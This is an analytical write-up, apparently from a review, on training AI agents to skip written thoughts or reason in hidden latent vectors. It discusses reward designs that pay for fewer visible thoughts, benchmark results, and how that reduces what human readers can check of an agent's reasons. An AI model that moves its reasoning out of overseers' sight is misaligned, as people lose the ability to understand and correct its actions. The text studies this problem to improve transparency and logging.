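Nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so the researchers trained the model on actions instead. They collected successful runs with written thoughts, replaced each thought with four vectors, and trained the model to produce the same actions as before. The vectors could take any values that made those actions more likely. Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to use them. If f is the share of steps with latent reasoning, the main part of the reward is

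1 + 0.3f for a correct answer, and −0.3f for a wrong one

A correct run earns up to 1.3 if it writes no thoughts at all, while a wrong run loses most if it wrote none.

| Test | Written thoughts | Always latent | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 38.2 (154) | 37.3 (94) | 38.4 (120) |
| Search, 7 billion parameters | 42.7 (236) | 40.5 (112) | 41.7 (133) |
| Tool calls, 4 billion parameters | 86.1 (760) | 88.8 (87) | 89.2 (117) |

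*Accuracy in per cent, with generated tokens in brackets. The search scores are averages over six sets of questions.*

When the model could choose, it generated 22% and 44% fewer tokens in the search tests and 85% fewer in the tool-call test, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The 85% saving is the weakest evidence about agents, because in that test the model writes all its calls in a single turn. O1-Pruner, which trains a model to write shorter thoughts, also achieved most of that saving while keeping the text readable. It cut the tokens from 760 to 156 and kept accuracy at 86.2%. In the search tests, where the written thoughts were already short, such methods saved only about 4% to 10%.

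It is also unclear how much the vectors contribute. With the larger search model, accuracy was 40.6% with one vector, 41.7% with four and 41.8% with eight. Jung and colleagues did not report results for an agent with no vectors, which would be an acting-only agent trained on the same successful actions. If that agent scored nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the training.

To a reader, a latent step looks like an acting-only step with a marker in front of it. Its vectors don't correspond to words, and nothing in the training encourages them to represent reasons that a person could recover. A researcher with access to the model could train a probe to predict a particular property from the vectors, but the prediction would not explain the action. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the loss of transparency and recommend written reasoning or extra logging where the stakes are high.

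### Can an earlier plan explain a step without a thought?

A step without a thought may be easy to explain. In an example from Ning and colleagues, the agent's first thought is a plan to search for two mountains, Trivor and Muztagh Ata. That plan already explains the second search, so another thought would only repeat it. A reader can check this by asking whether the plan includes the action and whether any observation since then should have changed the plan.

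The explanation is weaker when the agent has to respond to something new. In another run, the trained agent answers a question about how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *The Affair*. Its first thought proposes a search for the episode count. In the next step, the thought is empty and the agent searches again in slightly different words. The original plan explains why the agent is still looking for the number, but the reader has to infer that the first results were no use.

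After three searches in the same run, the agent writes in its last thought that it is confident "from my knowledge" that the season has ten episodes, and gives that answer. If the agent had left out this thought, a reader might think the answer came from the search results.

A plan can also explain a mistaken action. When an agent in the file-lock experiment acted on an outdated note, the note explained why it moved the file, but a reader relying on the note would not know that the file was now locked. A new thought would show whether the agent had taken the lock into account.

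Neither training method rewards the agent for leaving a record that a reader can follow. Agent-Omit's reward depends on success and tokens saved, so the model may skip a thought because an earlier plan covers the action, or because the action usually works. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the earlier plan and check whether the later action changed. Ning and colleagues did not do this, and their removal test measured only the final result and token count.

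Latent reasoning makes an agent's earlier written plans less dependable as explanations of its later actions, because the model may have revised the plan in its vectors. Often the agent has no written plan at the start. On five of Jung and colleagues' six sets of search questions, the 7-billion-parameter model used latent reasoning for the first step in more than half of its runs.

Developers can save thoughts in a separate log so that readers can still see them after they are deleted from the context. But the log should also record which thoughts the model could still see at each step. Otherwise, a reader might attribute the tenth action to a plan from the second step that was no longer in the model's context.
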